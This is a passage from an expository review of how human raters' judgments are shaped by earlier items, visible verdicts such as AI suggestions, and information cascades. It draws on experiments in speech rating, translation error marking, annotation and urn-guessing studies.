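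Other studies also point to similarity. According to *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness*, judges' scores for a gymnast moved towards the previous score when they believed the two gymnasts shared a nationality, and away from it when they believed the nationalities differed. In the "Idol" television contests, singers who followed a weak contestant tended to get worse evaluations than those who followed a strong one. *Sequential effects in preference decision* also found assimilation, and suggests that people who only report how much they like something have little need to compare it with what came before. Using any of these results to predict the direction of the effect in a new rating task would be risky.

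### The company an item keeps

Raters also respond to the overall quality of the items in a session, an effect researchers have measured with synthetic speech. Listeners usually score speech from 1 to 5, and the average is called a mean opinion score. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started from a large test of samples from 187 sources, mostly speech systems but also some real people. They then ran new tests using the same recordings from only the top 93, 46, 23 or 11 sources.

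In each new test, the scores of the weaker entries fell. The largest drop was 1.28 points, for the lowest-ranked of the top 11 systems. None of the recordings from those 11 had received a 1 in the original test, but many did once listeners heard nothing worse. No score rose by more than 0.15 points. Listeners apparently stretched their scores to fill the scale, though not completely, because they still gave high scores more often than low ones.

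The new tests used different listeners, who may have been harsher in general, but that would not easily explain why the weakest entries lost so much while the best lost almost nothing. Some of the systems chosen for their high scores had also been lucky the first time, but each had about 300 original ratings, so luck could account for only a small part of a 1.28-point fall.

Stretching the scale makes differences between similar systems easier to detect. In the original test, only 2 of the 55 possible pairs among the top 11 systems differed significantly. In the test with those 11 alone, 25 did, with only about a quarter more ratings per system. But stretching also means that scores from different tests are not comparable. Cooper and Yamagishi cite Tacotron 2, a speech system that scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in one from 2022. The studies differed in many ways, but better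 competitors probably account for some of the decline.

Pairwise comparisons should be less affected by the items a rater judged before. If a rater has just read several excellent answers and becomes harder to please, they judge both answers in the next pair more harshly, and the better one can still win. When raters score answers separately and a developer later converts the scores into pairs, the harsher standard may apply to only one answer in a pair.

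### Warming up

Sequence effects can also weaken as a session goes on. For the careful translation workers, the coefficient on the previous score was 0.044 in the first third of a batch, 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last. It fell even more, from 0.063 to 0.014, for workers who narrowly missed the stricter quality threshold, but did not fall for those who failed the checks altogether. Mathur and colleagues suggest that conscientious workers relied less on their last score as they learned how to use the scale.

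In an experiment in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers scored the same five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. Scores for good and bad items were closer together early in the sequence and further apart later. Workers who don't yet know what is coming may avoid the ends of the scale to leave room for something better or worse. A very good answer would therefore score lower if it came first than if it came later.

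People may also change their minds about what counts as good. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes this "criteria drift" among people who graded language model outputs while developing criteria for an automatic checker. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered some criteria only by grading. They added criteria when new kinds of bad output appeared and reinterpreted old ones to fit the model's outputs. Two participants who had wanted every entity in a response to be a proper noun later decided it was enough if most were.

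Criteria drift need not be a mistake, because the later standard may be better informed. But it still means the rater judges the first and last outputs in a session by different standards. The average score could stay flat throughout, so an analyst who checked only whether it rose or fell would miss the drift.

### Tiring, or just changing?

Agreement between raters can fall during a long project, as one might expect if they tire. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who spent more than two months labeling 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Agreement between the students, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

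The researchers saw signs of "autopilot" because runs of the same label grew longer, from an average of 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the late runs are only slightly longer than the average of about 1.6 expected if labels in the proportions of the finished dataset came in random order. A student who had begun to use one label more often would also produce longer runs.

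Speed doesn't explain the decline either. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and agreement fell most sharply after their pace had leveled off. The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labeled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute of one another and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues connect the growing delays to university deadlines. Near-perfect agreement on a subjective task is suspicious, though. The students could not see one another's labels, but those working at the same time may have been in the same room and talking. If so, the early agreement was too high, and the later fall partly reflects a return to independent judgment.

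A rater's judgments can change between sessions even when they are stable within each one. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which uses of a rhetorical device in research papers they found annoying. One annotator's rate among 2026 papers was flat within each batch but rose from 5.6% in the first to 10.0% in the second, which they labeled on a different day. A trend line through the whole dataset would have wrongly suggested gradual drift.

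### Tests on preference ratings

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) examined time on task in preference annotation, which they say no earlier study had done. They recruited 106 people and kept the 94 who passed an attention check. Each judged up to 20 pairs of chatbot answers, either as text or as speech generated from the same text. Participants saw or heard the two answers one after the other, scored each from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number, and then chose a winner or declared a tie.

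Scores did not drift as the session went on. Listeners' scores changed by an estimated 0.03 points per standard deviation of trial number (95% confidence interval −1.02 to 1.07), which would rule out a rise or fall of more than about 3.5 points out of 100 over a full session. The trend among readers was not significantly different. Both groups got faster, which Broukhim and colleagues interpret as practice because scores stayed stable.

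However, stable averages are weak evidence of stable rating quality, because a tired rater who clicks more carelessly may give the same average score with more noise. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that sessions of up to an hour are workable, but the average pair took 79 seconds as text and 136 as speech, so a typical session lasted about 26 minutes for text and 45 for speech. Many paid raters work far longer. The analysis also looked for a trend across trials but did not test whether each score depended on the one before, so assimilation or contrast could still have occurred.

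In the experiment, whichever answer came second scored about 2.6 points higher, with no significant difference between text and speech. This provides at least one estimate of the order effect for AI-generated speech, and the effect is in the direction we would expect if raters remember the last answer better.

### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that distressing work gradually changes what raters reward. They suggest that a strained rater may come to prefer answers that acknowledge the user's emotions immediately, validate the user unconditionally, and wait longer before steering them towards practical help. If so, developers would train models on preferences that partly reflect the raters' working conditions.

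Upsetting content could affect a rater's later judgments in two ways. Preference work sometimes includes prompts about abuse, violence or self-harm. If these affect the rater during the same session, judgments should drift as upsetting prompts accumulate. Strain could also carry over from other jobs if the same people label harmful content for safety teams, in which case their preferences should depend on their earlier assignments.

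Good evidence shows that content moderators suffer psychological strain, but none yet shows that such strain changes preference raters' choices. The experiment by Broukhim and colleagues does not settle the question, because they removed distressing material and kept sessions short. An unusually warm model would not settle it either, since the company may have deliberately trained it to be warm.

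Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their idea would lose support if preferences stayed stable over time after controlling for prompt topic, model version and guideline changes. Testing their most direct prediction, that a taste for validating answers grows with total exposure, requires records that only developers and their contractors hold. Even with those records, raters who see more distressing prompts may differ from the rest in other ways. An experiment could avoid this problem by giving every rater the same emotional but harmless pairs and randomly placing them before or after a block of distressing ones.

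## What happens when a rater sees an earlier verdict on the same item?

In many annotation projects, raters can see an earlier verdict on an item before they judge it, and that verdict can act as an anchor. It may be a colleague's label that they are reviewing, a model's label that they are correcting, or a reference answer in the guidelines. Some projects show raters their own earlier choice and ask them to explain it.

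Suppose a rater would have given an answer 5 out of 10, but sees a colleague's score of 8 and gives it a 7. The colleague may have noticed a strength that the rater would have missed, in which case 7 could be a better score than 5. Or the rater may have raised the score only because the colleague's was higher. We can't tell from the score alone which happened.

### Why raters move towards a visible verdict

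The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. One explanation for it is that people start from the number they see and adjust it towards their own view, but stop too soon. A rater who sees an earlier score of 8, for example, would decide that it is too high and settle on 7 because that is the first score that seems acceptable.

Or the rater may look mainly for evidence that the 8 is right, noticing the answer's clear structure and skimming past a factual error. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists this selective search as confirmation bias. Draws, Rieger and colleagues reviewed crowdsourcing studies from three years of one conference and concluded that cognitive biases could have affected the vast majority, but that researchers rarely checked for them.

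The rater may also be saving effort. Accepting the 8 may take one click, while rejecting it means reading the answer closely and perhaps writing a correction.

An experimenter can help separate these explanations by changing one part of the task at a time:

- If raters are saving effort, they should accept fewer verdicts when accepting takes as much work as rejecting.
- If they search selectively, the effect should shrink when they have to list an answer's strengths and faults before seeing the verdict.
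- If they adjust too little, their scores should follow the displayed number even when they know a computer picked it at random. This test is less clear-cut, because even a random number might direct a rater's attention.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effort explanation with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Workers judged whether each figure was correct, and a randomly chosen half also had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one.

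Workers who had to type corrections rejected fewer wrong figures than other workers, but also fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for workers' characteristics. Saving effort therefore explains some of the acceptances, but the experiment can't show how many because every worker saw suggestions. Offering the most accurate tenth of workers a £0.75 bonus made no difference, though it may have been too small to matter.

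### Approving a ranking and producing one

Researchers sometimes check an AI judge by asking people whether they agree with it. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) studied how well language models can control qualities such as humor. A model wrote five versions of a text, ranging from no humor to as much as possible, and GPT-4.1 ranked them by judging which were funnier. Three people then each saw GPT-4.1's rankings for six examples and could agree, somewhat agree or disagree. Agreement totaled 14 out of 18 points, with "somewhat agree" counted as half a point, and the researchers described the judge as fairly well aligned with people.

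If the three people had ranked the five texts themselves without seeing GPT-4.1's answer, a match would have been strong evidence, because a random ranking would match only one time in 120. But they saw its ranking, and we don't know how often they would have approved a bad one. Someone who reads the texts in the order displayed may feel that each text is funnier than the last and agree with the ranking, even if they would have swapped the third and fourth when ranking the texts themselves.

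A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let q be the share of rankings that people would consider correct after working out their own, and m the share of the other rankings that they approve anyway. If they never reject a ranking they consider correct, then:

agreement = q + (1 − q) × m

People agreed with the ranking in 14 of 18 verdicts, or about 78%. If they catch every faulty ranking, q is also 78%. If they approve a quarter of the faulty ones, q falls to 70%, and if they approve half, it falls to 56%. Researchers could estimate m, the share of faulty rankings that people approve, by including some rankings with two texts deliberately swapped. Even the 78% is rough, because it comes from only 18 verdicts by three people.

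### How far suggestions shift labels

When several people review the same suggestion, they may also agree more with one another. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this in a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers. In the main part, workers read excerpts from conversations about Covid-19 in New York and chose which of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust of vaccines. Some worked without help and others saw themes suggested by GPT-4. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

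Without suggestions, the majority of workers chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, the majority chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance.

The suggestions did not save time. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although some of the extra time was spent answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers felt more confident in their answers with the suggestions.

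Without suggestions, raters labeled only 4 of the 200 excerpts as mentioning a vaccination decision based on data. With GPT-4's suggestions listed below each excerpt, raters labeled 19 that way, so an analyst could have reached a different conclusion about what motivated people.

We can't tell from this experiment which labels were better. Unaided workers often disagreed with one another, and GPT-4 may have applied some themes more consistently than they did. Adding some deliberately wrong suggestions would have shown how readily workers accepted bad ones.

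In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) found a smaller shift among trained assessors. The assessors decided whether a source cited in an AI-written answer supported a sentence fully, partly or not at all. They gave the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time when they couldn't see its label and 72% when they could. The two conditions covered different topics, which may explain some of the gap.

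### Marking errors in translations

Professional translators often evaluate machine translation by marking each error and its severity. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had translators start from errors already marked by a system based on GPT-4. The translators could delete, change or add marks before scoring the translation out of 100.

Unaided translators marked an average of 0.45 errors per segment, which was usually about a sentence long. The AI marked 1.51, and translators who started from its marks ended up with 1.63. The average score fell from 81.8 to 76.7, even though the AI had not suggested a score. Translators who started from the AI's marks spent 52 seconds per segment instead of 58, about 10% less.

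With AI assistance, the correlation between two translators' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53. This could mean that the AI helped both of them notice real errors or that the same AI marks influenced both. The assisted scores matched a separate set of expert annotations somewhat better than the unaided scores did, which is stronger evidence that the AI helped.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, compared three sources of existing marks. Professional translators reviewed marks that they, another translator or an AI had made, without being told which. The first figure in each cell is for Chinese–English translation and the second for English–German:

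| Who made the original marks | Kept unchanged | Deleted | New marks per 100 original ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 81% / 83% | 11% / 10% | 30 / 41 |
| Another translator | 62% / 67% | 25% / 21% | 59 / 55 |
| An AI | 48% / 48% | 29% / 25% | 174 / 202 |

Translators were therefore far from accepting everything they saw. After they reviewed the AI's marks, the total number of errors marked was roughly 2.5 to 2.8 times the AI's count. Translators working alone had marked 2.7 times as many errors as the AI, so seeing its shorter list did not seem to lower their totals. But in the experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, the final count was close to the AI's.

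One possible reason for the difference is that the translators in Riley and colleagues' study had already marked the same translations and may have remembered some of the errors. The marking rules also differed. Despite the earlier pass, reviewing the AI's marks took only 12% less time than the original marking for Chinese–English and 2% less for English–German.

### When the suggestion is wrong

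Riley and colleagues tested whether translators reviewing existing error marks trusted them too much. In one document per language pair, they added false marks to words that none of three earlier translators had marked as errors. Reviewers left 13% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. The typical reviewer kept fewer, about 9% and 14% respectively, but one English–German reviewer kept 79%. A project that assigns one reviewer to each item could therefore get very different results depending on the reviewer.

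Zouhar and colleagues tested whether an AI's suggestions can also mislead by leaving something out. They inserted nonsense into some translations, such as "the meeting squirrels are never", without the AI flagging it. Translators who saw the AI's other marks caught the nonsense 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those working unaided. The marks evidently didn't stop them from reading the rest of the text, but nonsense is much easier to spot than a subtle mistranslation. Translators also became warier of the AI's marks, accepting 84% of them in the document just before one of these tests and 73% in the document just after.

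In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues made the first three AI figures either all correct or all wrong, but this made no clear difference to how workers handled the other seven. Workers who didn't notice the early errors would have had no reason to trust the AI less.

How often workers caught an error depended heavily on its type. They rejected 82% of figures with miscopied digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of those that broke the task's definition rules. Only 21% of workers accepted one correct AI figure, which they could recognize as correct only if they knew about two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity.

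Some of these mistakes would probably have happened without a suggestion, because the workers didn't understand the rules well enough. That is still a problem for human review, since reviewers are least likely to catch errors they couldn't have avoided themselves. Workers who had expressed favorable views of AI in an earlier survey also accepted more wrong figures, but fewer than half had taken the survey, and other differences between workers could explain the link.

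### Reference answers

A reference answer shows raters what a good answer looks like without giving them a score. For a factual question with one correct answer, this can help raters who don't know the subject. For an open question, raters may grade answers by how closely they resemble the reference. They would then mark down a good answer that takes a different approach, and might reward one that repeats a mistake in the reference.

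Zouhar and colleagues note that automatic translation metrics can become biased when they compare a translation with a human reference. To measure the effect on people, researchers could write two equally good reference answers and show each rater one at random. If answers scored higher when they resembled the reference the rater saw, the reference would be anchoring the rater's scores.

### Seeing one's own choice again

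Raters can also accept a verdict because they think it is their own. In Wu's experiment, the 50 participants sometimes had to justify an answer they had rejected, which the page presented as their choice. They pointed out the switch in only 18 of 200 trials (9%).

In 42 trials, people defended the answer they had rejected by citing details found only in it. In 69, they gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen, so they seem to have remembered something about it. Another 71 explanations, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match to either answer.

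One participant had chosen an answer linking Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly said Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it for being "specific and accurate".

A written justification is therefore weak evidence that the software recorded the right choice. If a bug had reversed those 200 labels, asking people to explain them would have exposed only 18 of the errors. A second-stage review that shows raters their recorded choice and asks for a reason could miss most mistakes of this kind.

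But Wu never asked participants to confirm their choice. They would probably have caught more switches if asked directly with both answers on the screen. Some may have noticed and kept quiet, since nine participants described the switch in a final questionnaire but had not objected to any at the time. People can revise their own work when that is the task. The translators in the study by Riley and colleagues, for example, changed or deleted nearly a fifth of their own marks.

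The experiment provides much less evidence about the quality of the original choices, because participants made them before the switch and the switch did not alter what the software had recorded. The 91% is therefore not an error rate for preference labels, and it should not be used as the corruption rate in Wu's separate experiment on how wrong labels affect reward models. Measuring how stable the original choices are would require showing people the same pairs again later.

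### When a good suggestion helps, and what it costs

Seeing an earlier verdict can make people more accurate. The best evidence comes from Riley and colleagues, who, for each document, had one translator review their own marks and two others review each other's. The first translator never saw the others' marks, so copying could not explain any increase in agreement between that translator and the other two.

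Agreement still rose. For English–German, the first translator and one of the others agreed on which of two translations was better, or that they were equal, 57% of the time before the reviews and 66% afterwards. For Chinese–English, agreement rose from 53% to 57%. The reviews apparently helped translators find real errors they had missed, but they required a second pass through every document.

Thakur and colleagues found some evidence that AI suggestions can also be worth following. They asked another person to judge 537 cases in which an assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed. Where the assessor had seen GPT-4o's label and rejected it, this person agreed with GPT-4o 52% of the time and with the assessor 37%. But this is one person's opinion, and the check covered only disagreements, so it would have missed any wrong GPT-4o labels that assessors accepted.

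Even an accurate suggestion can make a group of raters less reliable than they would have been alone. Suppose each label is simply right or wrong, unaided raters are right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A suggestion is right 80% of the time. When it is right, so are 95% of the raters who see it, but when it is wrong, only 40% of them are. The majority would then be right this often:

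| Number of raters | Without the suggestion | With the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 84% |
| 5 | 84% | 86% |
| 15 | 95% | 84% |

The suggestion helps a single rater a great deal, but it does harm when there are 15 raters, because a bad suggestion misleads most of them and the majority vote can't correct it. In practice, unaided raters also share some errors, so adding more of them would help less than the table implies. A suggestion therefore makes most sense when a project can afford only one or two labels per item.

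The loss of independence matters most when developers use the labels to test the model that suggested them. Schroeder and colleagues scored how well GPT-4's themes matched workers' labels, with 1 as a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same both times. Zouhar and colleagues warn of a similar problem in translation. Translators who had help from the GPT-4-based assistant ranked a translation system built on GPT-4 first. That system may have been the best, but the researchers took the result as a sign of bias towards systems that share a model with the assistant.

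They propose using two different language models to suggest errors. That would probably help, but different models can make similar choices. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with a score of 0.62, while the scores against unaided people's labels were 0.44 for Llama and 0.47 for GPT-4. Labels that people produced with GPT-4's help could therefore make Llama, as well as GPT-4, look more accurate than it is.

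## When does it become rational to copy earlier raters?

A rater who sees one earlier verdict may follow it out of misplaced trust or to save effort. When several earlier verdicts are visible, copying them can be the best way to get the right answer, even for a careful rater who disagrees. But if each rater in turn copies for this reason, they can all end up wrong. Abhijit Banerjee and, independently, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described this problem in 1992. The latter's version, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, is easier to apply to raters.

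### The first three raters

Suppose raters judge one after another whether answer A or answer B is better. One of them is better, and at the outset each is equally likely to be. Each rater forms a private impression that is right with probability p = 0.7, independently of the others. Raters see all earlier choices but not the impressions behind them, and they all want to be right.

The first rater has nothing else to go on and picks the answer that seems better. Say it is A.

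The second rater can infer that the first rater's impression favored A. If the second rater's impression also favors A, they pick A. If it favors B, the two impressions cancel out because they are equally reliable, and the second rater tosses a coin.

Suppose the third rater sees two votes for A. The first rater's impression must have favored A. The second rater's probably did too, but they may have favored B and chosen A by coin toss. If A is better, the chance of two votes for A is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½), or 0.595. If B is better, it is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½), or 0.195. The two votes therefore favor A by about 3.05 to 1. If the third rater's own impression favors B, it does so by only 7 to 3, which leaves odds of about 1.3 to 1 in favor of A, so the third rater should choose A whatever their own impression.

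The fourth rater can work this out, so the third vote gives them no new information. They face the same odds as the third rater and should also choose A, as should everyone after them, which is called an information cascade. If the first two raters disagree instead, their votes cancel out and the third rater is in the same position as the first. A cascade therefore begins as soon as one answer leads by two votes. With p = 0.7, this happens within two raters in 79% of sequences and within four in 96%.

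### More votes without more information

Bikhchandani and colleagues also derived the chance that a long sequence settles on the right answer:

P(right cascade) = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

For p = 0.7, this is 75.3%, so about one sequence in four settles on the wrong answer. The majority is right this often:

| Number of raters | Judging independently | Seeing all earlier choices |
|---|---|---|
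| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% |
| 5 | 84% | 75% |
| 11 | 92% | 75% |

Three independent raters do better than any number of raters who see earlier raters' choices. Agreement among raters who see earlier choices also looks far more convincing than it is. If 15 independent raters all chose A, the odds in favor of A would be about 330,000 to 1, but if the last 13 were in a cascade, the odds would stay at 3 to 1, where they were after the first two votes.

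Cascades waste even more information when the answers are hard to tell apart. If each impression is right only 51% of the time, a majority of 1,001 independent raters would be right about 74% of the time. A cascade would be right about 51% of the time, hardly better than a single rater.

In a cascade, a rater's own impression has no effect on their choice. Herding is broader and includes raters who move only partway towards a visible score, so that their own judgment still affects the score they give. Raters can also agree without copying, because one answer is clearly better. All these cases can produce identical choices, so Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, measured people's beliefs as well as their choices.

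A cascade is fragile because it rests on the impressions of very few people, however long it lasts. Suppose raters are in a cascade on A when the project posts a fact-checker's note in favor of B, and the note is only as reliable as one rater's impression. The odds for A fall from 3.05 to 1.3, so the next rater will choose B if their own impression favors it. The note would have the same effect after a thousand copied votes. By contrast, when people conform because they fear punishment for standing out, the pressure to conform grows as more people join in.

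### Changing the assumptions

If raters always follow their own impression when the evidence is evenly balanced, instead of tossing a coin, two matching votes reflect two matching impressions, and the cascade is right 84% of the time rather than 75%. A slightly overconfident second rater would do this and so help everyone who came later.

A first rater who is slightly better than the rest can make the group less accurate. If the first rater is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%, the second rater should copy the first even when they disagree. Everyone after that should do the same, so the group is right only 71% of the time. Greater skill is more useful later in the sequence. A later rater who is right more than 75.3% of the time should trust a contrary impression over the cascade, and others who know how good this rater is will take the rating into account. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer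 and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, point out that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which limited the influence of the most senior.

Finer rating scales often help because each rating reveals more about the rater's impression, but adding a middle option can stop raters from learning from each other. The 2021 survey describes a version in which people choose a point between 0 and 1 and lose the square of its distance from the truth. Let 1 mean that A is better and 0 that B is. With a third option at ½, a first rater who is 70% sure of A expects to lose 0.3 by choosing 1 but only 0.25 by choosing the middle. Everyone therefore picks the middle, and nobody learns anything from the earlier ratings.

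With five options, the first rater would choose ¾ or ¼, which reveals their impression. Later raters keep revealing theirs until one answer has four more impressions in its favor than the other, and that answer is then right about 97% of the time. But when impressions are right only 51% of the time, even 49 options work no better than three. The benefit also depends on raters using the scale to express confidence, whereas a label such as "A is much better" describes the size of the difference.

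In Banerjee's version, people choose from a continuous range, but cascades still form because only the exact right choice earns the reward. Someone who moves even slightly away from an earlier person's number loses the reward if that number was right. A project that rewarded raters only for exactly matching a hidden reference score could create the same problem on a 100-point slider.

If raters could see all the impressions behind earlier votes, wrong cascades would not last. The eleventh rater would have 11 impressions, including their own, and would be right 92% of the time, as often as a majority of 11 independent raters. But wrong cascades can still form and last forever if each rater learns only the previous rater's impression, or if asking others for their reasons takes even a little effort.

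In the simple model, raters need to know only which answer leads and by how much, so showing only the vote totals makes no difference. If a website shows how many people liked an answer but not how many passed it over, a low count can start a cascade of rejection, provided people have some idea how many have already looked.

It is less clear whether showing only a few earlier votes helps. *Information cascade on networks* (Hisakado and Mori, 2015) models some voters who always decide for themselves and others who follow the majority of the earlier votes they see. A lasting wrong majority is impossible if the followers see one or two votes, but possible if they see three or more. When everyone is fully rational, however, seeing even one randomly chosen earlier vote can be enough to cause a wrong cascade. The results differ because Hisakado and Mori assume a steady supply of voters who ignore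 everyone else.

Effort also matters a great deal for paid raters. If forming an impression takes any effort, the second rater has no reason to form one, because a contrary impression could at most produce a tie with the first rater's. Everyone then copies the first rater, and the group is right 70% of the time, however many people vote.

The second is that people may overlook how often earlier raters copied. If they treat every vote as an independent opinion, they become more confident as copied votes pile up. The cascade is then no longer fragile, and a single fact-checker's note may not end it.

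### Paying raters to agree

So far, raters have copied because they wanted to be right. Rewarding agreement gives them a different motive. In Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, people received a private clue about which of two states was the true one, then announced their decisions in turn. The researchers compared three ways of paying them:

- When people earned money for being right themselves, cascades formed as in earlier experiments.
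- When people earned money if the majority was right, cascades became much rarer.
- When people earned more for matching the majority than for being right, there were substantial cascades.

The second rule probably worked because it gave early voters a reason to follow their own clues, which gives later voters more information. Copying an earlier vote may give the right answer, but it adds nothing to the majority's accuracy.

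An annotation project creates an incentive like the third rule when it pays or keeps raters according to how often they agree with their colleagues. Suppose A leads by four votes to none and a rater is certain that B is better. If the rater expects others to keep choosing A, voting for B will only cost them money. Better evidence might not end this conformity, because each rater would also have to believe that the others were about to switch. Hiding the votes would prevent direct copying, but paying for agreement would still encourage raters to guess the most common answer instead of giving their own.

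### What people do in the laboratory

In 1997, the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published an influential test of the model. Participants took turns guessing aloud which of two urns the experimenters had chosen. Before guessing, each privately saw one ball from the urn, whose color indicated the right urn two-thirds of the time. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, reports that 64% of the 45 sequences contained a cascade that lasted to the end, and another 27% contained one that broke. But each sequence had only six people, so there was little time for a cascade to break. People whose own ball contradicted the cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time.

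Goeree and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 people, mostly paying them $1.00 for a right guess and $0.10 for a wrong one. At least one cascade began in every sequence, but how often it survived to the end depended heavily on the reliability of the balls:

| Chance that a ball points to the right urn | Sequences with an unbroken cascade |
|---|---|
| 56% | 5 of 172 |
| 67% | 20 of 150 |
| 75% (one extra session, 20 people per sequence) | 28 of 30 |

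In the main experiment, 84% of the people who broke a cascade had seen a ball that contradicted it, so their choices gave later participants useful information. The next cascade was right about 21% of the time after a wrong one broke, and wrong less than 6% of the time after a right one broke. Because people sometimes follow their own evidence when copying would be rational under the model, the 75% ceiling is probably too low for long sequences like these.

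In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 such experiments to measure how far people overweight their own information. A person should go against their own clue as soon as it is more likely to be wrong than right. The average participant did so only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, most participants did not follow them.

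Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found the same bias, but smaller. Weizsäcker had estimated from the data how reliable the clues were, even though the experimenters had set this in advance, and errors in these estimates could make participants look less rational than they were. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true values and a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. When following others was the better choice, people did so 60% of the time, against Weizsäcker's estimate of 44%. They switched to following others at odds of about 1.6 to 1, and still earned 87% of what they could have earned in these cases. When their own clue was the better guide, they followed it 92% of the time.

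On either estimate, the average participant would not copy as the third rater in the worked example, where the odds against their own impression are only 1.3 to 1. Some participants may not weigh the odds at all. *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained its data much better than rational updating did.

### When people are guessing

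In an urn experiment, everyone has a clue and knows how reliable it is. *Phase transition to two-peaks phase in an information cascade voting experiment* (Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi, 2018) used quiz questions instead, so some people knew the answer and others had no idea. Students chose between two answers to questions such as whether Tyrannosaurus rex lived in the Jurassic or the Cretaceous. They first answered alone, then again after seeing how some or all of the earlier students had voted.

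The larger experiment had 104 students in two groups and 120 questions, which produced 240 sequences of votes. Seeing the totals for all earlier votes made the results more lopsided in both directions. The number of sequences in which at least 85% of students were right rose from 13 when they answered alone to 104 when they saw the totals. The number in which no more than about a quarter were right also rose, from 8 to 42.

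How many students knew the answer largely determined which way a sequence went:

| Share right when answering alone | Sequences with a wrong majority after seeing the totals |
|---|---|
| 45–55% | 16 of 43 |
| 55–65% | 9 of 46 |
| 65–75% | 2 of 45 |
| Over 75% | 0 of 46 |

In another 60 sequences, fewer than 45% of people answering on their own were right, usually because the question misled them. Showing students the vote totals rarely corrected the majority, which was still wrong in 49 of the 60.

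Mori and colleagues used the students' behavior to simulate up to a million voters. In the simulation, a wrong majority could last indefinitely if more than 93.4% of voters did not know the answer and so were open to influence. Below that level, the majority eventually became correct. The exact threshold depends on the model, because sequences of about 50 people are too short to show the long-run outcome.

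These lasting errors seem to conflict with the self-correction that Goeree and colleagues observed. The results differ partly because someone who is guessing has no clue of their own with which to break a cascade, and partly because the students saw only totals. In an urn experiment, if 40 people have chosen A and the next chooses B, the person after that sees that the latest voter broke away, which suggests that this voter had a contrary clue. Someone who sees only a total of 40 to 1 can't tell when the dissenter voted. Totals are therefore as informative as a full history only in the simple model, where nobody breaks a cascade.

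### Does annotation meet these conditions?

The model fits best when a question has a right answer that raters cannot easily check, such as whether a source supports a claim. It also requires raters to see several earlier votes and to care about being right. Raters who are paid per item and face no check on accuracy may copy because it is quicker. Their votes would look like a cascade, but new evidence might not end the copying because the raters would not be looking for any.

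Raters would probably also trust their own impressions less than the participants in urn experiments did. Those participants had a clue of known reliability, while someone comparing two similar chatbot answers may have no real opinion, and so little private information to give too much weight to. No laboratory cascade experiment seems to have tested people on such comparisons.

When "better" is a matter of taste, whether copying is rational depends on what the project asks raters. Suppose 70% of people would prefer answer A after reading both carefully and 30% would prefer B. If the project asks which answer most people would prefer, each rater's own preference is a clue that is right 70% of the time, and the model still applies. If it asks which answer the rater prefers, those who choose B are not mistaken, and other people's votes give them little reason to change their minds.

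Copying would also damage data about taste, but differently. If raters voted independently, their votes would approach a 70–30 split, and a developer could see that the preference for A is fairly weak. In a cascade, the votes would be almost unanimous, and about a quarter of the time they would favor B.

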